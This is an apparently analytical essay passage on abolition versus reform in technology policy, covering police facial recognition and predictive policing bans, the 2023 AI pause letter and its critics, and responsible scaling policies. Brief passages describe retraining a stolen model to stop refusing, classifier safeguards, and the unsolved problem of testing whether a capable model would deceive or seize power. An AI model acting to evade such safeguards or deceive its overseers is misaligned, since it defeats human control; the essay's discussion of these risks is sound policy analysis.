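Most alerts can also be wrong even when the error rate is low. If ten of the 50,000 people are on the watch list and the software finds nine of them, police get 59 alerts at an error rate of 0.1%, and 50 of those (85%) are wrong. This explains the false-positive rate of more than 90% that Buolamwini (2020) reported to Boston's city council in *Oral Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*. The rate came from a British police force that had also stored the faces of over 2,400 innocent people. It is the share of alerts that were wrong, so it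 is a poor guide to the chance that the software will flag any one passer-by.

### Los Angeles

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in the Skid Row district of Los Angeles, has fought police data systems since 2011. Its 2018 report on predictive policing, which Community Resource Hub's *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018) summarises, called for an end to the programmes rather than more transparency or oversight.

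Its main target was Operation LASER, which ran from 2011 to 2019. Police used software from the data company Palantir to score people on their likelihood of future crime, and used crime data to pick zones where they sent officers on missions. Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* records that the programme's creators compared this approach to a surgeon removing tumours. Nearly half of the people on the target lists were Black, compared with fewer than one in ten of the city's residents. A fifth of the people labelled "chronic offenders" had never been arrested.

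The Coalition also counts six men and boys, all Black or Latino, whom police killed in or around LASER zones during six months of 2016. The count doesn't show that the programme caused the deaths. Police sent more officers to these zones because they expected violence there, and the Coalition gives no figures for similar areas outside the zones.

The police department ended LASER in April 2019 and stopped using PredPol a year later. The month it dropped PredPol, it announced "Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing", promising to measure results and provide accountability. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan about predictive policing with one about community policing. The Coalition calls this co-optation. It cites an email that law professor Andrew Ferguson sent to a deputy chief a month after LASER ended, suggesting a "predictive policing 2.0" with more focus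 on police accountability. It also points out that Axon, which sells body cameras, helps fund a reform group that wrote the department's body-camera policy. The department later paid Axon $36 million.

The Coalition says that it forced the end of LASER. Organisers pressed for years, but an audit also helped. Rahman's *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* (2022) takes the figure on people with no arrests from a review by the Police Commission's inspector general, dated 12 March 2019, a few weeks before the programme closed. The police chief attributed the end of PredPol to the cost of the pandemic.

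Shakeer Rahman, a lawyer who organises with the Coalition, argues that if police gave up data, they would be left with only the officers' own racism, which data was supposed to replace. He takes this as a reason to abolish the police. A reformer can take it as a reason to keep the software, or at least as a warning that banning it alone may not help the people police stop. Abolishing a police tool and abolishing the police are different demands, and an argument for one isn't automatically an argument for the other.

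### Bans, letters and boycotts in 2019 and 2020

On 14 May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban police and other municipal departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). The police union had emailed supporters a form letter to send to the city's legislators, and favoured amendments from a local crime-prevention group (Biometric Update, *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law*). The law took a reformist approach to other surveillance tools, requiring city departments to write policies for them and get the legislators' approval (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*).

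Then came the protests of June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Benjamin noted that the Minneapolis department had already adopted many of the standard reforms, including implicit bias training, body cameras and community engagement. Several things happened within a few weeks:

- Boston's city council voted unanimously for a ban on facial recognition, and two US senators introduced a bill to stop federal law enforcement from using it, as Democracy Now! reported.
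- Santa Cruz in California, which had been one of PredPol's first customers, banned predictive policing.
- More than a thousand mathematicians signed a letter urging colleagues to stop working with police departments, above all on predictive policing. They also asked for public audits of high-impact algorithms, so even this boycott had a reformer's demand in it.
- Another thousand or more researchers and practitioners signed a letter from the Coalition for Critical Technology against a paper on predicting criminality from photographs.

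The last of these shows most plainly why abolitionists distrust fairness as a standard. Harrisburg University had announced software that could tell from a picture of someone's face whether they were a criminal, "with 80% accuracy and with no racial bias". The signatories objected to the attempt itself. In passages quoted by Legal IT Insider, they wrote that the category of criminality is itself racially biased and that publication by a major publisher would help to legitimise such research. An audit could not fix a program that looks for a property faces do not have. Springer then announced that it would not publish the paper. But it told VentureBeat that its editor had decided on 16 June to reject it and had informed the researchers on 22 June, so the campaign may have had little to do with the outcome.

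IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their sales halts in the same month. IBM's chief executive cited racial profiling and mass surveillance. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. Microsoft's promise covered only police, and it was unclear whether that included federal agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration. Documents obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed that Microsoft had been trying to sell face recognition to that agency since at least 2017. Specialist firms made no such promises, and Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs taken from the internet, continued to sell to police.

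### Auditors who asked for bans

Some of the people who had measured the errors later asked for bans. Buolamwini's October 2019 testimony, *Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538* (Buolamwini, 2019), backed a Massachusetts moratorium on government use of face surveillance. In June 2020 she told Boston's councillors to ban it, because the capacity for abuse, the lack of oversight and the limits of the technology posed too great a risk "even if error rates improve". That year she also helped write the proposal for a federal regulator. She evidently saw no contradiction between wanting a ban on government face surveillance in one city and a licensing system for face software more generally.

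Deborah Raji, who ran the follow-up audit with Buolamwini, said in an interview for Radical AI's *IBM, Microsoft, and Amazon Disavow Facial Recognition Technology* that for a long time she believed a system was good enough if it worked. She changed her mind after she joined an engineering team and saw data sets that included almost nobody who looked like her. In June 2020 she appeared with Benjamin on Science Friday, which introduced them as two experts who wanted to ban facial recognition entirely.

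Raji told the programme about tenants in a Brooklyn building whose landlord wanted to install face recognition at the entrance. When she talked to them, she found that they feared he would use it to monitor their comings and goings and drive them out, whereas an outsider might have guessed that they were worried about accuracy or data security. More accurate software would have made the monitoring easier.

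This is stronger evidence of an alliance than the coalition letter that cited *Gender Shades*, because the auditors appeared in person and asked for the same law as the abolitionists. Their reasons differed, however. Much of Buolamwini's testimony was still about error rates, and she didn't argue for abolishing the police.

### One finding about bias, several uses

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence of bias. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, interviewed 18 people in and around Chicago about a crime-forecasting algorithm that University of Chicago researchers had published in 2022. No police department was using it. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers, and five worked in or with the public sector, including two police officers.

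The algorithm's developers had found that when crime rose in richer areas, arrests rose there and fell in poorer areas. They concluded that an overstretched police force was putting wealthy neighbourhoods first, and recommended allocating patrols according to need. This bias differs from the one Lum and Isaac found in Oakland, where using police records to allocate patrols would have sent still more of them to heavily policed areas. In Chicago, correcting the bias could put more officers in poor neighbourhoods.

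Some interviewees wanted that. Three academics, one of them a developer, treated the finding as a problem of police allocation, and a senior researcher said that poor communities were both over-policed and under-policed. One officer denied any bias. Crime and its victims were concentrated in Black and Brown neighbourhoods, he said, so police followed the data there. He wanted to try the new tool. The developer did not want police to use it directly to decide on patrols, but had published the code and could not control what others did with it.

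People from community organisations mostly interpreted the finding differently. One said that police shouldn't use such a tool "in any way, shape or form". Others saw the bias as a sign of segregation and decades of neglect, and wanted the affected neighbourhoods to get money instead of patrols. A research group had applied the method to the police instead, building a simple model of police misconduct from residents' complaints.

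Marta Ziosi and Dasha Pruss contacted 62 people, of whom 18 agreed to talk and only eight had direct knowledge of the algorithm. The interviews show the range of uses but not how common each one is. They also leave open what residents of heavily policed areas want. An officer described a "silent majority" who wanted police there, and a community worker said that older Black residents ask for more police because it is the only tool they know, but both were speaking for other people.

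### What happened to the bans

About two dozen other US cities had followed San Francisco by March 2024, according to *Wired*'s *5 Years After San Francisco Banned Face Recognition* (2024). That month, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E with 60% of the vote. According to a later city ordinance, the change lets police acquire or use new surveillance technology for up to a year before legislators act. KQED's voter guide, *Proposition E*, listed public cameras and drones with facial recognition among the things it would allow.

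In July 2026 the local news site 48 Hills judged in *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* that San Francisco's ban had been "undercut into ineffectuality", and complained that private businesses were now watching people as well. Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that the city's legislators were about to consider a bill that would further reduce oversight of surveillance. Other governments relaxed their rules sooner. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020 and lifted most of the ban in 2022, and Virginia restricted its use by local police in 2021 and loosened the restrictions a year later.

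Police can also get around a ban that is still in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other police departments to run face searches for them. City councils have no authority over federal officers. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that US immigration officers were identifying people with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

Some cities have still moved to restrict police surveillance. Milwaukee's police department has banned facial recognition, although Blake (2026), in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*, found in September 2026 that cases involving its past use were still in the courts. Defence lawyers and civil rights advocates were asking how accurate the matches had been and whether the police had disclosed them. In San Diego, a council committee voted in October 2026 to end the city's use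 of Flock licence-plate readers, according to Bowen (2026), in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*. The mayor could veto the decision. The full council voted in November to remove the cameras, and Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, reported that several members had changed their minds amid concern about privacy and police abuse. Licence-plate readers aren't facial recognition, but the San Diego vote suggests that fear of how police might use a working technology can persuade a council to remove it. San Francisco kept its plate readers that autumn, with safeguards that Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid (2026), in *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards*, considered inadequate.

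Congress has not passed a moratorium on facial recognition. Members introduced a bill in June 2020 and reintroduced a version on 25 September 2026. Mills (2026) writes in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that the new version would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and would withhold some grants from states without matching bans. Earlier that year, the ACLU had filed two more lawsuits over wrongful arrests, in Maryland and Florida.

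*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 campaigns against algorithms in policing, welfare, hiring and other fields, 16 of them outside the United States. In 24 cases the owner dropped the system. The researchers picked well-documented cases, so 60% is not a success rate for campaigns in general. A system counted as dropped may also still be in use elsewhere, as with PredPol, which some police departments gave up and others kept. The campaigns tended to pass through similar stages, and one of the earliest, gathering evidence about how the system worked and whom it hurt, is very close to an audit.

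### The European Union's prohibitions

The EU's AI Act contains the most far-reaching ban on police AI and the most detailed exceptions. Its prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025.

The Act forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as scanning a crowd's faces against a watch list, in places open to the public. It makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can begin first and apply within 24 hours. The Act does not prohibit biometric searches of recorded footage, but it classes them as high-risk and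 attaches conditions.

It also forbids anyone to rely solely on profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may still use software to support a human judgement that already rests on objective facts about someone's involvement in a crime. The rule covers only predictions about individuals, so it generally wouldn't apply to a program like PredPol, which forecasts places. LASER's personal scores come closer to what the Act forbids, but a police force could argue that arrest records are facts and not just a profile.

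Britain, outside the EU, has no equivalent. Police in London and South Wales scan crowds with live facial recognition, and in August 2025 the government announced ten more camera vans for seven other forces. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance coalition calls for ban on predictive policing* describes a campaign for a wider prohibition than the EU's, covering forecasts about groups and locations as well as individuals. The campaigners want to abolish predictive policing but reform the rest of police AI through rules on transparency and redress.

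### Replies from reformers

The simplest reply is that police sometimes use these tools for good. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The “plutonium of AI”* (2019) cites finding a missing child, a use that leads some people to prefer regulation to a ban. Stark could answer that the harm to everyone else outweighs such cases. But EU lawmakers, who heard many of the same arguments, made an exception for missing people, and it is hard to imagine an elected legislature that would not.

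Reformers also argue that abolition lacks voter support. *Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepts that some harms of policing can be ended only by abolition, but says that abolitionists have won no lasting change in policy. Liberal support for their proposals collapsed in 2021, after a nationwide rise in homicides. The article proposes using machine learning to decide where police and prisons are needed, and then abolishing as much of both as possible without increasing crime. Few abolitionists would accept this, because it relies on the kind of forecast that they think inherits police bias, and because a similar tool in Chicago led its makers to recommend moving patrols rather than cutting them.

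Reformers also object that a ban leaves the system running if a mayor vetoes it, voters overturn it or lawmakers fill it with exceptions. If campaigners asked only for prohibition, there may then be no duty to test the software, log the searches or tell defendants about a match. In Milwaukee, ending the use of facial recognition did nothing by itself to check the matches that police had already relied on. San Francisco's informal searches through other departments are harder to audit than a licensed system would be. Reformers therefore think campaigners should demand audits before a ban, or at least alongside it, so that some oversight remains if the ban fails.

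The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition replies that oversight lasts no better than bans. In June 2020 New York City passed the POST Act, which requires police to write use policies and impact assessments for their own surveillance tools. Within months its supporters called it weak and accused the police of trying to evade it. San Francisco's experience also supports the Coalition's argument. The city's 2019 law combined a ban with an approval process for other tools, as cautious reformers would advise, and Proposition E weakened the approval process as well.

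## March 2023: AI ethics critics reject the pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause. The institute is a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Abolitionists in AI ethics had argued for years that companies should not build certain systems, and now people worried about AI safety were asking companies to stop building one. The shared wish for a halt did not make the two groups allies, and some of the best-known critics of language models, whose research the institute had cited, publicly rejected the letter.

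### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every major developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit them, so that any system that followed them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

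The signatories argued that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. They feared machine-made propaganda, the loss of most jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. They said unelected technology executives should not decide whether to take these risks. They cited the halting of human cloning, some research on dangerous viruses, and eugenics as precedents.

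The letter's request was narrow. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it was not seeking to ban all AI research or to withdraw products already on the market, so GPT-4 would stay on sale. Reformers could support most of the letter's other demands, including new regulators, watermarks for AI-made media, audits and certification, and legal liability for harm. By the institute's count, 31,810 people signed.

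### The Stochastic Parrots authors reply

The first work cited in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Its authors included the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major, and the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had lost their jobs at Google in the dispute that followed the paper. The four replied to the letter on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had since founded.

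Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

One objection was that the institute focused on the wrong harms. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four wrote that harms from AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. Their list, reproduced in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, covers exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. None of these requires a model stronger than GPT-4, so a pause in training would not remove them. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking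 on that call* (2023) reports a similar complaint from the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, that the letter proposed nothing against present harms. That was too harsh, since the letter called for liability and watermarking, which would both help with harms already happening.

The disagreement went beyond present harms versus future risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which the institute had also cited, argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse without becoming superintelligent. Shiri Dori-Hacohen takes existential risk seriously but still criticised the letter. She said AI did not need human-level intelligence to aggravate dangers such as climate change.

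The DAIR authors also argued that the letter exaggerated what the software could do, and that phrases like "powerful digital minds" encourage people to trust a chatbot's output and blame the machine for what its makers did. Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender later put this more strongly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and wrote that the models could not reason. They also complained that outsiders could not check whether GPT-4 was solving new problems because OpenAI would not describe its training data.

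The critics' complaint about secrecy was fair, but their claim that these systems cannot reason has held up poorly. By late 2026 language models were doing long, difficult work in mathematics and programming that the comparison with a toy does not explain. Their point about blame still holds, because a company is as responsible for a capable product as for a weak one.

Critics also distrusted the people behind the letter. Elon Musk signed it, and his foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. He had also registered a new AI company, X.AI, two weeks before the letter came out. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" and that ignoring existing harms was a privilege some people did not have. The DAIR authors also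 objected to the institute's links with longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority. A few early signatures were fake, including Chinese president Xi Jinping's.

A rich donor with a rival business can still be right that the race was dangerous, but all of this makes an alliance harder.

Instead of a pause, the DAIR authors wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They thought a six-month pause would only slow the race to build ever larger models. That race, they wrote, was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", but a set of decisions made for profit.

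The AI Now Institute made a similar argument in *Large Scale AI Models*, published the same spring. It said that only a few very large companies have the data and computing power to build these models, and that the industry's talk of a scientific turning point distracts from those companies' control and from known problems with discrimination, privacy and environmental harm. On this view, a pause would do little, because the same companies would still own the same models when it ended.

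The dispute over the letter was an odd test of an abolitionist alliance, because neither side asked for large language models to be abolished. The safety campaigners asked for a temporary halt, and the ethics critics asked for regulation. The two sides agreed mostly on the reformist half of the letter.

### One community or two

Journalists soon began to describe a schism between AI ethics and AI safety. Bender objected to the word in a July 2023 essay, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, arguing that the two groups had never been one community. She saw AI ethics as a body of scholarship on the harms of automated systems and did not regard the AI safety group's fears as scholarship. In her view, the press had paired the two, and they were now competing for policymakers' limited attention.

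She is largely right about the history. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. It traces the other camp, which it calls "Alignment", to older problems in control theory and a community that formed around existential risk. Many people in each camp had had little contact with the other.

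Bristow and colleagues find plenty of common ground between the two camps despite their separate origins. Both blame competition between companies and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the root disagreement is over how likely people are to build AI they cannot control. Those who think the chance is negligible find it hard to believe that anyone else worries about it in good faith, and disputes over money and urgency follow.

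### Gebru and Torres on the ideology behind the race

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took the ideological criticism furthest in a 2024 article on the "TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost anything a person can, comes from these movements. They trace the movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They also argue that people who talk about "safe" general AI are part of the race to build it, and that the language of safety helps companies avoid responsibility.

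OpenAI is good evidence for part of this, since it began as a safety project and by 2023 was leading the race. The evidence for the link to eugenics is weaker. Bristow and colleagues report that people inside and outside the alignment camp reply that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. An idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. It is also hard to see why people who wanted to build a god whatever the consequences would ask everyone to stop.

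Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a product against its purpose, as when they load a bridge with the traffic it must carry. A system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so nobody can specify the tests that would show it to be safe. They therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks and not to attempt general AI.

This position is closer to abolition than anything in the pause letter, and close to what many on the "stop" side of AI safety believe. Both hold that developers should not build such a system because nobody can show it to be safe. Yet Gebru and Torres direct their article partly against AI safety itself. In 2024 the two groups made nearly the same demand, but they did not come together while one held the other responsible for the problem.

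### Replies from the pause's supporters

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Reuters that citing researchers meant only that they supported that particular sentence, not that they endorsed the letter. He said Musk had not helped draft it, and that short-term and long-term risks both deserved attention. His account of the citations is a reasonable defence of the footnote, since the 2021 coalition letter against facial recognition had cited audits in the same way.

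Others in AI safety answered more sharply. According to Bristow and colleagues, they complained that their critics offered insults ("fearmongering", "pseudo-religious") instead of reasons to think advanced AI would stay under control. They said that if it might not, working only on today's harms was like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

Some people with AI ethics concerns did back a halt. Marc Rotenberg, a veteran privacy lawyer who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the letter. On 30 March his organisation went further and asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new commercial releases of GPT-4, calling the product biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy.

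Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who had studied at MIT, questioned 37 of the signatories, mostly technical experts, and summarised the answers in *Communications of the ACM*. Many were not mainly worried about existential risk, and many neither expected nor advocated a pause. They signed to alert regulators and the public, or to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, the power of large technology firms and abusive conditions for the workers who label training data, which make up much of the DAIR authors' own list. Thirty-seven people cannot represent more than 30,000, but their answers suggest that part of the letter's support came from people who shared its critics' concerns.

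### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its more than 350 signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023).

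Altman and Hassabis both signed the May statement, which contained no demands, whereas the March letter had called on their companies to pause. Critics who already suspected that talk of extinction served the industry took this as confirmation. Hanna and Bender connected the statement with the "toothless" voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House that summer, and told the public not to fall for the manoeuvre. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already posed risks.

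The best reply comes from Swoboda, Uuk (who works at the Future of Life Institute) and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They point out that academics, politicians and campaigners with nothing to sell also signed the statement, and that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that frightens the public about its own technology risks stricter rules. Still, a warning about distant systems burdens a company much less than a rule about the product it sells today, and the statement contained no rules; responsible scaling policies came later.

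### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

One claim in the distraction argument is that hearing about extinction makes people care less about harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

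In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

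As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table gives their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. A distraction effect would appear as a negative number. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

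| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
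| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, but only one of those is statistically clear. The one negative effect, on impact, narrowly misses the usual 0.05 cut-off and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones. If reading about extinction distracts ordinary readers, the effect is too small or too unreliable for these experiments to detect.

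The experiments are much less informative about the rest of the argument. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight afterwards, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. More importantly, people can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with limited time has to choose. The DAIR authors and Bender were mainly worried about such choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

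The evidence on law and funding is thinner and mostly goes against the critics. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on deepfakes and other present problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued and that searches for the subject had held steady or grown. The exception is Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. The critics could reply that a government's choice of summit agenda is exactly the kind of decision they meant.

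Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning bias and abuse out of training data may do nothing to help control a superintelligent system, and a regulator with limited staff might have to choose between the two. They also cannot show how much more money AI ethics would have received, or which laws would have passed, if nobody had been talking about extinction.

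## 2023–2026: responsible scaling or a pause

The extinction statement of May 2023 committed its signatories to nothing. That September, Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, published the first responsible scaling policy. The company promised to stop training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Reformers in AI safety hoped to get a pause this way without first persuading everyone that it was time for one. Abolitionists thought a promise to stop later would mostly give companies permission to carry on.

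### How a responsible scaling policy works

Much of the idea of responsible scaling came from ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. The team was part of the Alignment Research Center, which the computer scientist Paul Christiano ran, and later became the independent non-profit METR.

A responsible scaling policy sets capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model too dangerous to handle with current precautions. A typical threshold is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. For each threshold, the developer lists the safeguards it will need. Security measures prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief could use to run the model. Deployment measures keep customers from misusing the model. The developer tests new models against the thresholds, and a stopping clause applies if a model crosses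 one before the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its 2023 models were at level 2. Level 3 would apply to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse.

The tests have to find out what a model can do when someone pushes it hard. A model that refuses to discuss toxins may still know a lot about them, and someone who stole it could train it to stop refusing. Anthropic therefore counted a model as having any ability that extra training could bring out for less than 1% of the model's total training cost.

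Anthropic also promised to test its models again whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Developers use this measure to track the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic promised to design the tests to give warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed would therefore be tested again at four times its effective compute, before it reached the danger point at about six times.

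A year later, Anthropic conceded in its public log of the policy that its methods could not predict such distances with confidence. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The delay hardly matters, but the loss of the sixfold margin is more serious because the testing schedule relied on it.

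### A biological-weapons threshold, step by step

Suppose a developer with a policy like Anthropic's of May 2025 tests whether its new model helps people plan how to make a dangerous pathogen. Volunteers with ordinary science degrees score 20% on average with only a web browser, and 60% when they also have the model. The table follows the model from planning to release.

| Stage | What the policy requires | What a pause campaigner would demand |
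|---|---|---|
| The developer plans the training run | Nothing new, because the previous model stayed below the threshold | Do not start, since nobody can show beforehand that the bigger model will be safe |
| The test shows that the model helps novices | Act as if the model has crossed the threshold, even if the result only fails to rule it out | Tell the government and halt all training runs of this size, at every company |
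| Filters against misuse are ready, but security against theft is not | Hold back the release and stop training anything as capable, unless temporary measures protect the model equally well | Stop, and let outsiders decide when the stop ends |
| Security is ready, and expert testers fail to get dangerous help from the model | Release the model and resume training | Stay stopped, because filters and locks do not help anyone control a more capable model |
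| A later model nears the next threshold | Have that level's safeguards ready in time | Stay stopped until somebody knows which safeguards would work |

Responsible scaling policies and pause campaigns are closest when a safeguard is missing. Both then call for a stop, but they disagree about who may end it. They are furthest apart before training starts, when the policies require nothing and the campaigners already oppose the training.

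On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards followed a plan Anthropic had outlined the year before and included classifiers, which are separate models that scan questions and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. Reformers can fairly count this as a success, because a company named a danger in advance, tested for it, and added protection that no law required.

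Eight days before that release, though, Anthropic had narrowed the level 3 security standard. Version 2.2 excluded theft by sophisticated insiders in general, whereas the standard had previously explicitly excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but it shows that a company that writes its own requirements can easily adjust them just before they apply.

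### The dispute of autumn 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, argued in October 2023 that good scaling policies are pauses with stated conditions. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have in mind some condition for ending it, so campaigners should write that condition into the policies and press companies and governments to adopt them. He thought a bare call to pause gave legislators nothing to enact. He also expected companies to give up future profits more readily than present ones, and governments to find it easy to bind the last few companies once most had signed up.

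Testers could check whether a model was able to do something dangerous, but nobody yet knew how to check whether a model capable of seizing power would try to. Hubinger wanted every responsible scaling policy to leave that second test openly blank, so that a company whose models became that capable would have to stop until researchers understood models' inner workings well enough to rule out deception. If they never did, the stop would be permanent. This is hard to distinguish from an abolitionist's demand, except that it relies on companies not to fill in the blank when they reach that point.

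Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that the institute's pause letter was an objection to the race itself and did not depend on any particular capability. He disliked the assumption that a company would pause "until" it had the right safeguards, because such safeguards might not exist, and because a company that paused alone would face the same competitive pressure to resume as it had faced not to stop. He wanted developers to show outside bodies that the next step was safe before taking it.

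The two men disagreed about what should happen when nobody knows whether training is safe. The 2023 policies let training continue unless a test found danger, while Aguirre's rule would stop it unless somebody demonstrated safety. The difference would hardly matter if tests were excellent, but it matters a great deal when they are poor. Anthropic's 2024 policy moved some way towards Aguirre's position by treating a threshold as crossed when the company could not show otherwise, though the company still made that judgment itself.

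Christiano took a position between supporters of responsible scaling and supporters of a pause. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that very good policies could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold, and he praised Anthropic's policy for setting concrete triggers. But he did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, because some companies would never adopt them and nobody would properly check those that did. He accepted that the public could reasonably refuse to call a private company "responsible" if it caused a 1% risk of extinction. He wrote that a lasting, global pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce the risk further, but he thought it politically unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger.

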